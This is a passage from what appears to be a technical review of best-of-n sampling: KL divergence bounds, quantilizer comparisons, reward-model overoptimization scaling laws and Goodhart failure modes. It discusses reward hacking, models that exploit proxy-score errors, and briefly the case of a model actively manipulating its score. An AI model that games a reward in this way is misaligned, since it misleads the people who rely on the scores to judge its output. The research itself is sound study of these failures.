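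As n grows, best-of-n settles on the top-ranked answer, and the divergence levels off at ln(1/p), where p is that answer's base probability. The divergence may rise in steps. In one constructed example with 200 possible answers, the best, second-best and third-best have base probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The divergence rises to about 2.3 nats once best-of-n reliably finds the third-best answer, stays near that level until n is large enough to find the second-best, and then climbs again.

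The estimator needs only n and ε, the base probability of the answer that best-of-n returned. With P = 1 − (1 − ε)^n, the chance that at least one of n draws produces an answer that likely, it is

(1 − P) × [ln n + (n − 1) × ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + P × ln(P/ε).

This estimate treats the returned answer as the top block of percentiles and applies the smooth formula to everything below it. It reduces to the usual formula when ε is much smaller than 1/n, and is close to ln(1/ε) when ε is much larger than 1/n. A developer averages the estimate over many runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of randomly generated tests support the conjecture, but they have not proved it. The estimate is noisy when a rare top answer appears in only some runs.

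Published graphs that plot best-of-n's win rate against the formula overstate its KL divergence, so the true trade-off between the two is at least as good as the graphs show.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate that any method can reach at a given KL divergence. The win rate is the probability that the reward model scores a method's response above a fresh draw from the base model, so it equals the average percentile of the method's responses. The optimal method multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where u is the response's percentile and the constant c sets the strength of the optimization. Best-of-n uses a factor proportional to u^(n−1) instead, and its win rate is nearly as high at the same KL divergence.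 The gap is largest at n = 2, where the KL divergence is 0.19 nats and best-of-2 wins 66.7% of comparisons, compared with 67.6% for the optimal method. At 3.62 nats, best-of-100 and the optimal method both win 99.01%.

The same reward model selects the answers and determines which ones win. If it gives high scores to made-up statistics, answers containing them count as wins, so the theorem is about efficiency in raising the proxy reward.

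Win rates also ignore how much better the winner is. The highest average proxy reward at a given KL divergence comes from the tilted distribution, which gives answer y the probability

D(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where r is the proxy reward, β sets the strength, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a standard way to train chatbots on human preferences, aims at this distribution. Best-of-n looks only at ranks, so it generally does a little worse. If proxy rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the tilted distribution raises the average by 2.69 at 3.62 nats, and best-of-100 raises it by 2.51. The larger number is also a ceiling. Mroueh shows that when the tails of the proxy reward are no heavier than a bell curve's, no method can gain more than √(2σ² × KL), where σ is the standard deviation for a bell curve and a similar measure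 of spread otherwise. A better algorithm cannot break this limit, though a base model with heavier reward tails might.

The two distributions are rarely identical. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for continuous rewards, e^(βr) is proportional to u^(n−1) if and only if the proxy reward has a maximum and answers' shortfalls from it follow an exponential distribution with the right scale. There is no particular reason to expect a real reward model to meet this condition.

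For very long answers, the match is more general. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) studies a simplified model that draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, with a reward that sums the tokens' scores. The number of draws grows with length as n = e^(mδ), where δ is the KL divergence allowed per token. The best draw almost always has nearly the same mix of tokens as a typical answer from the tilted distribution, so the two methods get nearly the same reward per token. The paper also shows that any method that stays within the KL limit and nearly matches the optimal reward must be close to the tilted distribution. As answers get longer, the divergence between the best-of-n and tilted distributions, divided by the number of tokens, therefore goes to zero.

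Tokens in language are not independent, since each word depends on what came before. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which the next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that adds up local scores. This removes the least realistic assumption, but the result still does not cover a reward model that scores an argument as a whole.

The required number of draws is a bigger practical problem. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer takes about 22,000 draws and a 500-token answer about 5 × 10^21. Dividing by length also means that the total difference between the two distributions can keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the answers do. Mroueh's bound for finite n can be extremely loose. For proxy rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1, the bound is almost 900 nats at n = 2, while the actual divergence is 0.28. Numerical experiments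 by Yang and colleagues provide better evidence for practical values of n. With random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the total divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

All of these results assume that KL divergence is the right measure of departure from the base model, which is open to doubt. In experiments by Gui and colleagues, some trained models matched the win rate of a model trained to imitate best-of-8, but they wrote answers nearly twice as long, and their estimated divergence did not reflect the change in length. The researchers also point out that a model trained with a penalty on estimated divergence may learn to exploit errors in the estimate. Best-of-n avoids this problem because its divergence follows from n and the procedure does not optimize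 against an estimate of it.

### Comparison with a quantilizer

A q-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) if its cutoff does not split an answer, because it then multiplies the probability of every answer it can return by exactly 1/q. Beirami and colleagues analyze the version that keeps drawing until an answer reaches a minimum score, and show that the number of draws alone gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence. If the fourth draw is the first to reach that score, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83 nats.

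Whether best-of-n or the quantilizer is better depends on what they have in common.

| Rule | Mean percentile | KL divergence (nats) | Likelihood-ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 0.990 | 3.62 | 100 |
| Quantilizer with the same KL (q = 0.027) | 0.987 | 3.62 | 37 |
| Quantilizer with the same mean percentile (q = 0.020) | 0.990 | 3.92 | 50 |
| Quantilizer with the same cap (q = 0.01) | 0.995 | 4.61 | 100 |

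At equal KL, best-of-100 gets a higher mean percentile than the quantilizer, whose average answer is about 36% further from the top of the ranking. This ratio is nearly the same for any large n. At an equal cap, the quantilizer gets the higher mean percentile.

The order reverses because a KL budget limits the average logarithm of the factor, while a cap limits only the largest factor. Under a KL budget, it is better to use large factors on the very best answers and smaller ones just below them. Under a cap, a quantilizer can use the largest allowed factor on its whole top fraction.

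Researchers who rank methods by win rate per nat will therefore tend to favor best-of-n over the quantilizer, as Beirami and colleagues do. They note that drawing until an answer passes a threshold raises reward more for the same amount of computation. A developer worried about hidden harms would compare the two methods at an equal cap and prefer the quantilizer.

### Rare disasters under a KL budget

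Suppose a harmful answer has a base probability of one in a million, and a developer limits KL divergence to 3.62 nats, the same as best-of-100. A system can stay within that limit and still give the harmful answer 31% of the time if it behaves like the base model in the other 69% of cases. The log-ratio is 12.6 nats for the harmful answer and slightly negative for everything else, which averages 3.62.

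| Limit on the system | Most often it can give a one-in-a-million answer | Most often it can give a one-in-a-trillion answer |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 3.62 nats | 31% | 15% |
| Best-of-100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Quantilizer with the same KL | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 27 billion |

All three systems have the same KL divergence. Making the harmful answer a million times rarer cuts its maximum probability by a factor of a million under a cap, but only by about half under a KL budget. The KL limit tightens only logarithmically as the answer becomes rarer, so it protects much less than the cap against very rare harmful answers.

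*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that a system under a KL penalty can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward and be no more useful than the base model. This can happen when the error in the proxy has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, so that a few rare answers get enormous scores. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so their size gives these answers no extra weight.

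A distribution close to best-of-n need not obey the cap either. If the tilted distribution moves 1% of its probability to a harmful answer that best-of-100 almost never gives, the KL divergence of best-of-100 from the tilted distribution rises by only about 0.01 nats. A model trained toward the tilted distribution may therefore be close to best-of-n in KL divergence and still be far more dangerous.

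Both limits belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order. At order 1 the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence, and as the order increases, large factors count for more. At infinite order it is the logarithm of the cap. For best-of-100, the bounds in Mroueh rise from 3.62 nats at order 1 to 3.92 at order 2 and 4.61, or ln 100, at infinite order. The range is narrow because best-of-n doesn't raise the probability of any rare answer by an enormous factor. For the system that gives the harmful answer 31% of the time, the divergence rises from 3.62 nats at order 1 to 12.6 at infinite order.

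Soft best-of-n approximates the tilted distribution by drawing n answers and picking one at random, with weights proportional to e^(βr). The n-fold cap still holds because the result is one of n independent draws. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on the method's KL divergence for any β, but this bound is looser than the usual formula for plain best-of-n. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, proved that the divergence of soft best-of-n never exceeds that of the tilted distribution. They also give an upper bound that a developer can estimate from the weights alone, by averaging ln n minus the entropy of the weights over many batches of draws. This upper bound is never more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, above the divergence of the tilted distribution.

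## How true quality rises and falls as n grows

KL divergence measures how far selection has moved a model's answers, but not whether they have improved. To measure improvement, researchers have to grade selected answers at many values of n. Estimating the win rate at just one value to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues (2022) used a gold reward model instead of human graders. Most later measurements of overoptimization follow their design.

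### A reward model in place of people

The grader, called the gold model, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained to follow instructions. The base model was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The experiment had three stages.

1. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to the same prompts and labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. This gave them 100,000 comparisons.
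2. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
3. They drew many answers to each prompt, up to 60,000 in the largest run, selected the answer with the highest proxy score and recorded its gold score.

They also shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the base model's answers averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the average unselected answer.

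They used a method from WebGPT to estimate the whole curve from one pool of answers, because running best-of-n afresh for every n would waste most of the samples. Suppose the pool holds four answers ranked by proxy score, which form six possible pairs. The top answer has the higher score in three pairs, the second in two and the third in one, so the best-of-2 estimate weights their gold scores by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The same counting works for any n up to the size of the pool. When n equals the pool size, only one answer per prompt counts, so the estimates are noisiest at the largest n, where selection is strongest.

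Results for a single prompt are erratic. Here are some of the answers that best-of-n, using a proxy with 12 million parameters, selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
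| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

As n grows on a single prompt, the proxy score of the chosen sample never falls, because adding samples can't lower the maximum. The gold score goes up, down and up again, and its curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

### The fitted curve

For best-of-n, that average closely follows

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β sets how quickly the gain wears off. The square root is a natural choice of axis. If gold scores follow a bell curve and a developer selects on the gold score itself, the average rises almost in a straight line with d, with a slope of about 1.3. An imperfect proxy starts with a lower slope and then bends downward.

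Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rise roughly in proportion to d but curve slightly.

The peak follows from a little calculus. The slope of R is α − 2βd, which is zero at

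d = α/(2β).

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The gold score returns to the base model's level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak.

If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Setting ln n − (n − 1)/n equal to 6.25 gives ln n ≈ 7.25, so n is about 1,400.

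| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 54% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 79% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 1.02 | 81% |

The peak is very broad. Best-of-4 already gets more than half of the possible gain, and best-of-100 gets 94% of it with a fourteenth of the samples needed to reach the peak. Going far past the peak lowers true quality only slightly on average. Overoptimization would not cancel the gain completely until about 200 billion draws, and a developer in this example would run out of computing power long before then.

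With a worse proxy, true quality peaks and declines at a smaller n. When α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1 nat, or about six draws. The whole gain is gone by n ≈ 150, and beyond that the selected answers are worse on average than unselected ones.

### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, selection could reach a higher gold score, and β fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Developers can therefore predict the peak for a large reward model from experiments with small ones.

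More training data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance, and gold scores improved very little. Above that, all the proxies improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold scores as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave much better ones. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to selection, whether their accuracy comes from size or from data.

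The size of the base model made surprisingly little difference to where the gold score peaked. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. For best-of-n, the same KL divergence means the same n, so a developer who upgrades the base model could perhaps keep the old value of n. However, a comparison of only two sizes is limited evidence for this.

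Reinforcement learning against the same proxies followed a different formula:

R = d(α − β ln d).

In this formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very light training. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Each training step changes the model left by earlier steps, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. For best-of-n, it grows with the logarithm of n.

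The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first has a lower gold score at the same proxy score, but later reaches a somewhat higher peak. A KL budget that is safe for one method therefore gives little guidance for the other. Adding an explicit KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, and its effect was much like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

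### How much selection a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) addressed this gap in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* by asking how large a KL budget a dataset of M comparisons can support.

They begin with a simplified model. There is a fixed collection of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers relevant. The designer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Whatever the designer does with the data, the average gain over the base model is at most

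σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K in this formula is the ceiling on what any method can gain at a given KL divergence. The other term comes from the number of answers the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the designer can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of 2pM draws from a bell curve grows with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

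Aouad and colleagues also show that a designer can get within a factor of about √2 of this limit. The designer uses the M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, which gives the full ranking of that set, and then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer. The gain is roughly σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(p√(2M))}), and it grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy.

The practical rule is to let the KL budget grow by the same amount as ln(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Each doubling of the data adds 0.69 nats to the budget, which for best-of-n means doubling n. The achievable bound contains √M in place of M, so under that bound a hundredfold increase in data supports only a tenfold increase in n. Suppose a developer finds that n = 100 works best with a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons. With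 a million comparisons, the theory suggests an n somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. The developer could not have calculated the original 100 from the theory, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

The theory also does not explain why quality falls. Its formula levels off once K exceeds the logarithmic term. In the proof, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and selecting harder on such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward. This is not guaranteed for a trained network, so the size of any decline has to be measured in experiments.

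Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series as the gold model. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold gain for each proxy.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the peak gain closely followed a + b√(log M), with an R² of 0.992 (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, at 0.571 and 0.803. Plain log M reached 0.990, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M). With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. The two are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a graph of √(log M) against log M never departs from a straight line by more than about 4%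 of its total rise. For the two larger proxies, the advantage of √(log M) was clearer when the labels had no noise. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the tilted distribution.

Under either formula, returns to data diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is a 500-fold increase, but √(log M) rises by only 40%. The experiment always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the number of prompts also grew, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit may come from the wider range of prompts, so a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

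### Curves from newer reward models

When problems have checkable answers, researchers can count correct answers instead of using a gold model. With many recent reward models, the share of correct answers on such problems does not decline over the range of n tested so far.

Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions, then ranked the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received the question and answer in the normal format, accuracy had no statistically significant decline with any of them up to n = 256. On the harder set, accuracy with a Skywork reward model was highest at n = 256, while accuracy with the Tulu-3 reward model peaked at n = 64 and then fell by half a percentage point, within the margin of error.

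When Tulu-3 received only the answers, in a different chat format, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 percentage points by n = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual format caused no significant drop, so the unfamiliar format probably contributed to the decline.

Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on PPE, a public benchmark with five kinds of task and 32 stored answers to each prompt. Of the 65 pairings of model and task, six had an unusually low share of correct answers among the top-scoring eighth, all in code generation. Four of those six showed clear losses from selection.

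| Reward model | Best n | Fall in correct programs by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus produced the familiar rise and fall in quality. With the other three, any amount of selection gave worse programs than picking one at random. Nemotron-340B, one of those three, has about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest proxy Gao and colleagues trained, so size alone does not prevent this failure.

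Better training data may keep accuracy rising as n grows. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on 26 million carefully filtered comparisons. On the same five PPE tasks, including code, accuracy kept rising with n for every model on every task except the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The developers ran these tests on their own models.

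Other studies find that the effect of increasing n varies. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as n grows on some datasets and rises steadily on others. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* found a decline on GSM8K, where Gui and colleagues saw none with normally formatted input, so the outcome depends on the models as well as the task. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) tested best-of-n up to n = 30 on writing tailored to individual users and found nearly flat curves in two of 15 cases, where the proxy score was almost unrelated to quality.

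The curves without a downturn stop early, so they don't rule out a peak at larger n. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is still rising at n = 32 and n = 256, and it peaks near n = 1,400. The curves do rule out an early peak for many combinations of task and reward model, which matters because most developers only have enough compute for small n.

### How far a gold model can stand in for people

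The best evidence that human judgments of quality rise and then fall with optimization comes from Stiennon and colleagues, whose work predates the gold-model experiments. They used reinforcement learning to optimize summaries against an early version of their reward model, with varying strength, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Stronger optimization made them worse even as the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

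Stiennon and colleagues also had people judge best-of-n summaries, up to n = 2,048. When summaries were selected with ROUGE, the word-overlap score, quality peaked sooner and much lower than with reward models, and then fell much faster. The KL divergence at n = 2,048 is only 6.6 nats, so this was a fairly mild test of the reward models. They also found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality when their average proxy reward was the same, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the base model. Gao and colleagues later saw the same pattern with a gold model, which gives some support to their use of one.

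Human studies like this are rare. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observes that nearly all earlier work on overoptimization relies on synthetic settings, and calls their difference from real settings an important concern. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to roughly imitate the complexity of human preferences, which a network of limited size can't fully capture. In the original experiments, the gold model had only twice as many parameters as the largest proxy and belonged to the same family.

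Gao and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that reward models may be more similar to one another than to people. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate long answers, selection favors long answers and both scores rise, even where readers would see only padding. Shared errors like this make the gold score peak at a larger n than true quality does. The gold model can also make separate mistakes on the unusual answers that strong selection finds, and these could move the peak either way. In the riddle example, it scored "pothole" slightly above the standard answer, "sponge."

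Human labels are also noisier than synthetic ones. People disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, while the original gold model always labeled the same pair the same way. Aouad and colleagues tested part of this difference by drawing each label at random, with probabilities based on the gap in gold scores. This reversed about a third of the labels, but the peak gain still grew at about the same rate. However, labelers can also make consistent mistakes, such as preferring answers that only appear to meet their needs, and experiments that treat the gold model as the truth by definition leave these mistakes out. Aouad and colleagues did not test their formula with human preferences.

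This suggests that the curve has the same general shape for human readers but peaks at a different n. Noisy labels and shared errors both suggest that it peaks earlier than in a synthetic experiment with the same number of comparisons.

Creative writing shows how much can depend on the grader. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, with reader votes as the labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges learned from its verdicts, and the researchers then used those judges to train story-writing models. They did not use best-of-n. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. (According to Aouad and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that quality also rises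 and then falls in versions of this method that have no separate reward model.)

In these runs, too, the gold rating often peaked and then declined. In one run, it fell from 803 to 501 on the Elo scale. But a high gold rating did not guarantee good writing. At the peak of another run, 94% of the stories had the same opening line.

Raychev and colleagues also checked one of their main findings with a second judge, a larger Qwen3 model. The gold model had usually rated writers higher when they were trained with judges that gave a verdict directly than with judges that reasoned first. In the two cases tested, the gold ratings differed by 135 and 269 points, which correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82% on the usual Elo scale. The second judge preferred the same side in 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) in the first case and 25 of 40 (63%) in the second. The researchers call the check, which was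 small and used no human judges, inconclusive.

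## Why selecting harder can make answers worse

Best-of-n tends to select answers that the reward model overrates, even if the reward model has no bias on ordinary answers. An answer can rank first out of 100 because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both help. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) describes best-of-n in terms of the winner's curse, the economists' name for the tendency of auction winners to overpay. When several companies bid for an oil field, for example, the highest bid usually comes from one that overestimated how much oil is there.

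### Random error slows the gains

Suppose the true reward V of the base model's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and follows the same bell curve. U then has a standard deviation of √2.

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy reward averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. V and X have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of the score. Best-of-100 therefore raises the true reward by an average of 1.77, while selecting by the true reward itself would raise it by 2.51.

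Gao and colleagues derive the general rule, which for averages of zero is

average V at a given U = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

With best-of-100, doubling the error's standard deviation cuts the gain in true reward to 1.12. With equal variances, best-of-10,000 raises the true reward by 2.72, and the winner's score is too high by another 2.72. The overestimate grows with n, but so does the true reward. Halving every score would remove the overestimate without changing which answers win.

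A decline needs something more. Write R(u) again for the average true reward of answers at percentile u of the proxy ranking. Gui and colleagues show that going from n draws to n + 1 changes the average true reward by

∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dR(u),

which adds up the rises and falls of R with weights that peak at u = n/(n + 1). Whether the 101st draw helps thus depends mostly on whether R is rising or falling around the 99th percentile. If R never falls, more draws never hurt. Independent bell-curve error can't make R fall, and Gui and colleagues extend this to a wide class of independent errors whose tails are no heavier than exponential.

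Gao and colleagues did see true quality fall, so they looked for other causes in David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect of random error "regressional" and list three other categories.

- **Extremal:** the proxy tracks true reward among ordinary answers but not among extreme ones.
- **Causal:** the proxy relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but selecting long answers need not make them more informative.
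- **Adversarial:** the model writing the answers actively manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for this, and warned that their formulas might break down for stronger ones.

They expect causal failures to slow the gains in much the same way that random error does, and they think extremal failures caused most of the decline. Their experiments did not separate the two kinds of failure.

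### Rare, enormous errors

Independent error can cause a decline in answer quality if it has heavy tails, which thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. Values that exceed a high threshold on a heavy-tailed curve often exceed it by a wide margin, whereas on a bell curve fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it.

How an answer gets a very high score depends on how quality and error are distributed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, compares bell curves with heavy-tailed distributions. With bell curves, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly good answer with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from an enormous value of either quality or error and an ordinary value of the other. If error has the heavier tail, the enormous value is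 almost always the error.

A companion post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, sketched a proof, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, published the full result. If the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, then as the threshold t rises,

average V among answers with U ≥ t → average V among all answers.

As q shrinks toward zero, a quantilizer's answers therefore become no better on average than unselected ones. The same holds for best-of-n as n grows, because it is a quantilizer with a random cutoff. But Kwa and colleagues also proved that selection can raise the true reward without limit if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit.

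A small change to the bell-curve example has a similar effect. Suppose the reward model malfunctions on one answer in 1,000, regardless of the answer's quality, and gives it an arbitrary score above 100.

| n | True reward with bell-curve error only | True reward with misfires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

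Scoring errors rarely affect which answer best-of-n picks at n = 10, but at n = 10,000 at least one answer of average quality almost certainly gets a very high score by mistake, and best-of-n returns it.

Exponential tails are a borderline case. Suppose half of all answers are correct, correct answers score one point higher on average, and the error follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, which has exponential tails on both sides. At very high scores, correct answers outnumber incorrect ones by a constant factor of e, or about 2.72, so accuracy levels off at 73% as more answers are drawn. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes "weak" Goodhart effects, where further optimization becomes useless, from "strong" ones, where it lowers the true reward.

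In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 draws, true reward eventually declined under four heavy-tailed error distributions, at all six levels of correlation tested between proxy and true reward. A stronger correlation only delayed and softened the decline. A fifth distribution, with tails only slightly heavier than a bell curve's, showed no decline, though in theory one must occur far beyond 512 draws.

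Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other Starling 7B. They scored tens of thousands of random token strings and 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly resembled a bell curve, although Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores, on strings that the chat model would almost never write. This is reasonable evidence against common, enormous errors, but 16,000 samples would probably miss a defect that affects one answer in a million.

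Error that is independent of true reward also can't push the average true reward below that of unselected answers, whatever the error's distribution. Because such errors are equally likely at every level of quality, a higher score is never evidence of an especially bad answer. In the code tests of Gui and colleagues, however, selecting with some reward models gave worse programs than choosing at random. One of these models was a Starling 7B model, despite the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the declines Gao and colleagues measured also come from dependence between error and true reward, though they can't exclude heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models.

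### Errors that depend on quality

A commenter on the 2023 post had already objected that independence is implausible. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar situations, but elsewhere it may be unrelated, or even inversely related, to what they want. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more human-looking dummies than humans.

A more ordinary example is a reward model that has learned to favor longer answers. Let L be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations above the average, and suppose it follows a bell curve. The reward model scores length alone, so U = L. The true reward is L − L²/2, which rises until an answer is one standard deviation longer than average and then falls. Compared with unselected answers, best-of-5 raises the average true reward by 0.76 and best-of-10 by 0.68, while best-of-100 lowers it by 0.23 and best-of-1,000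 by 1.57. The true reward falls even though the scores have no heavy tail, because the highest-scoring answers are too long.

An unbiased reward model can fail in this way too. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores every answer outside the range from −1 to 1 perfectly. Within that range it adds bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2, so its scores are right on average at every level of quality. Very high scores come mostly from mediocre answers with large positive errors, because the error's wider bell curve produces extreme values far more often than the true reward's does. As selection gets stronger, the average true reward returns to zero.

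If a reward model's errors vary most among bad answers, best-of-n can end up choosing worse answers than random selection would. Gui and colleagues prove that when the errors are normally distributed with a spread that depends on the true reward, best-of-n eventually returns answers from the quality level with the widest spread. In one of their simulations of this failure, the reward model still ranked pairs of answers correctly about 83% of the time.

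*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a rough formula for when the decline begins. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the wider spread, the top incorrect score catches up with the top correct score at about

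n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Take a difference in means of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers.

| Spread of incorrect answers' scores | How often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one | n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 73% | about 3,000 |
| 1.5 | 71% | about 7 |

The two reward models would score almost equally well on a standard benchmark of paired answers, but one becomes unreliable after a handful of draws. Pairwise accuracy predicts whether best-of-2 beats a single draw, but it is of little use for predicting how well best-of-n performs when n is large.

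*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports that when true reward and error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect. That can't hold for every form of dependence, since in the example of the unbiased reward model the tails are light and the whole gain from selection is still lost.

### Answers unlike the training data

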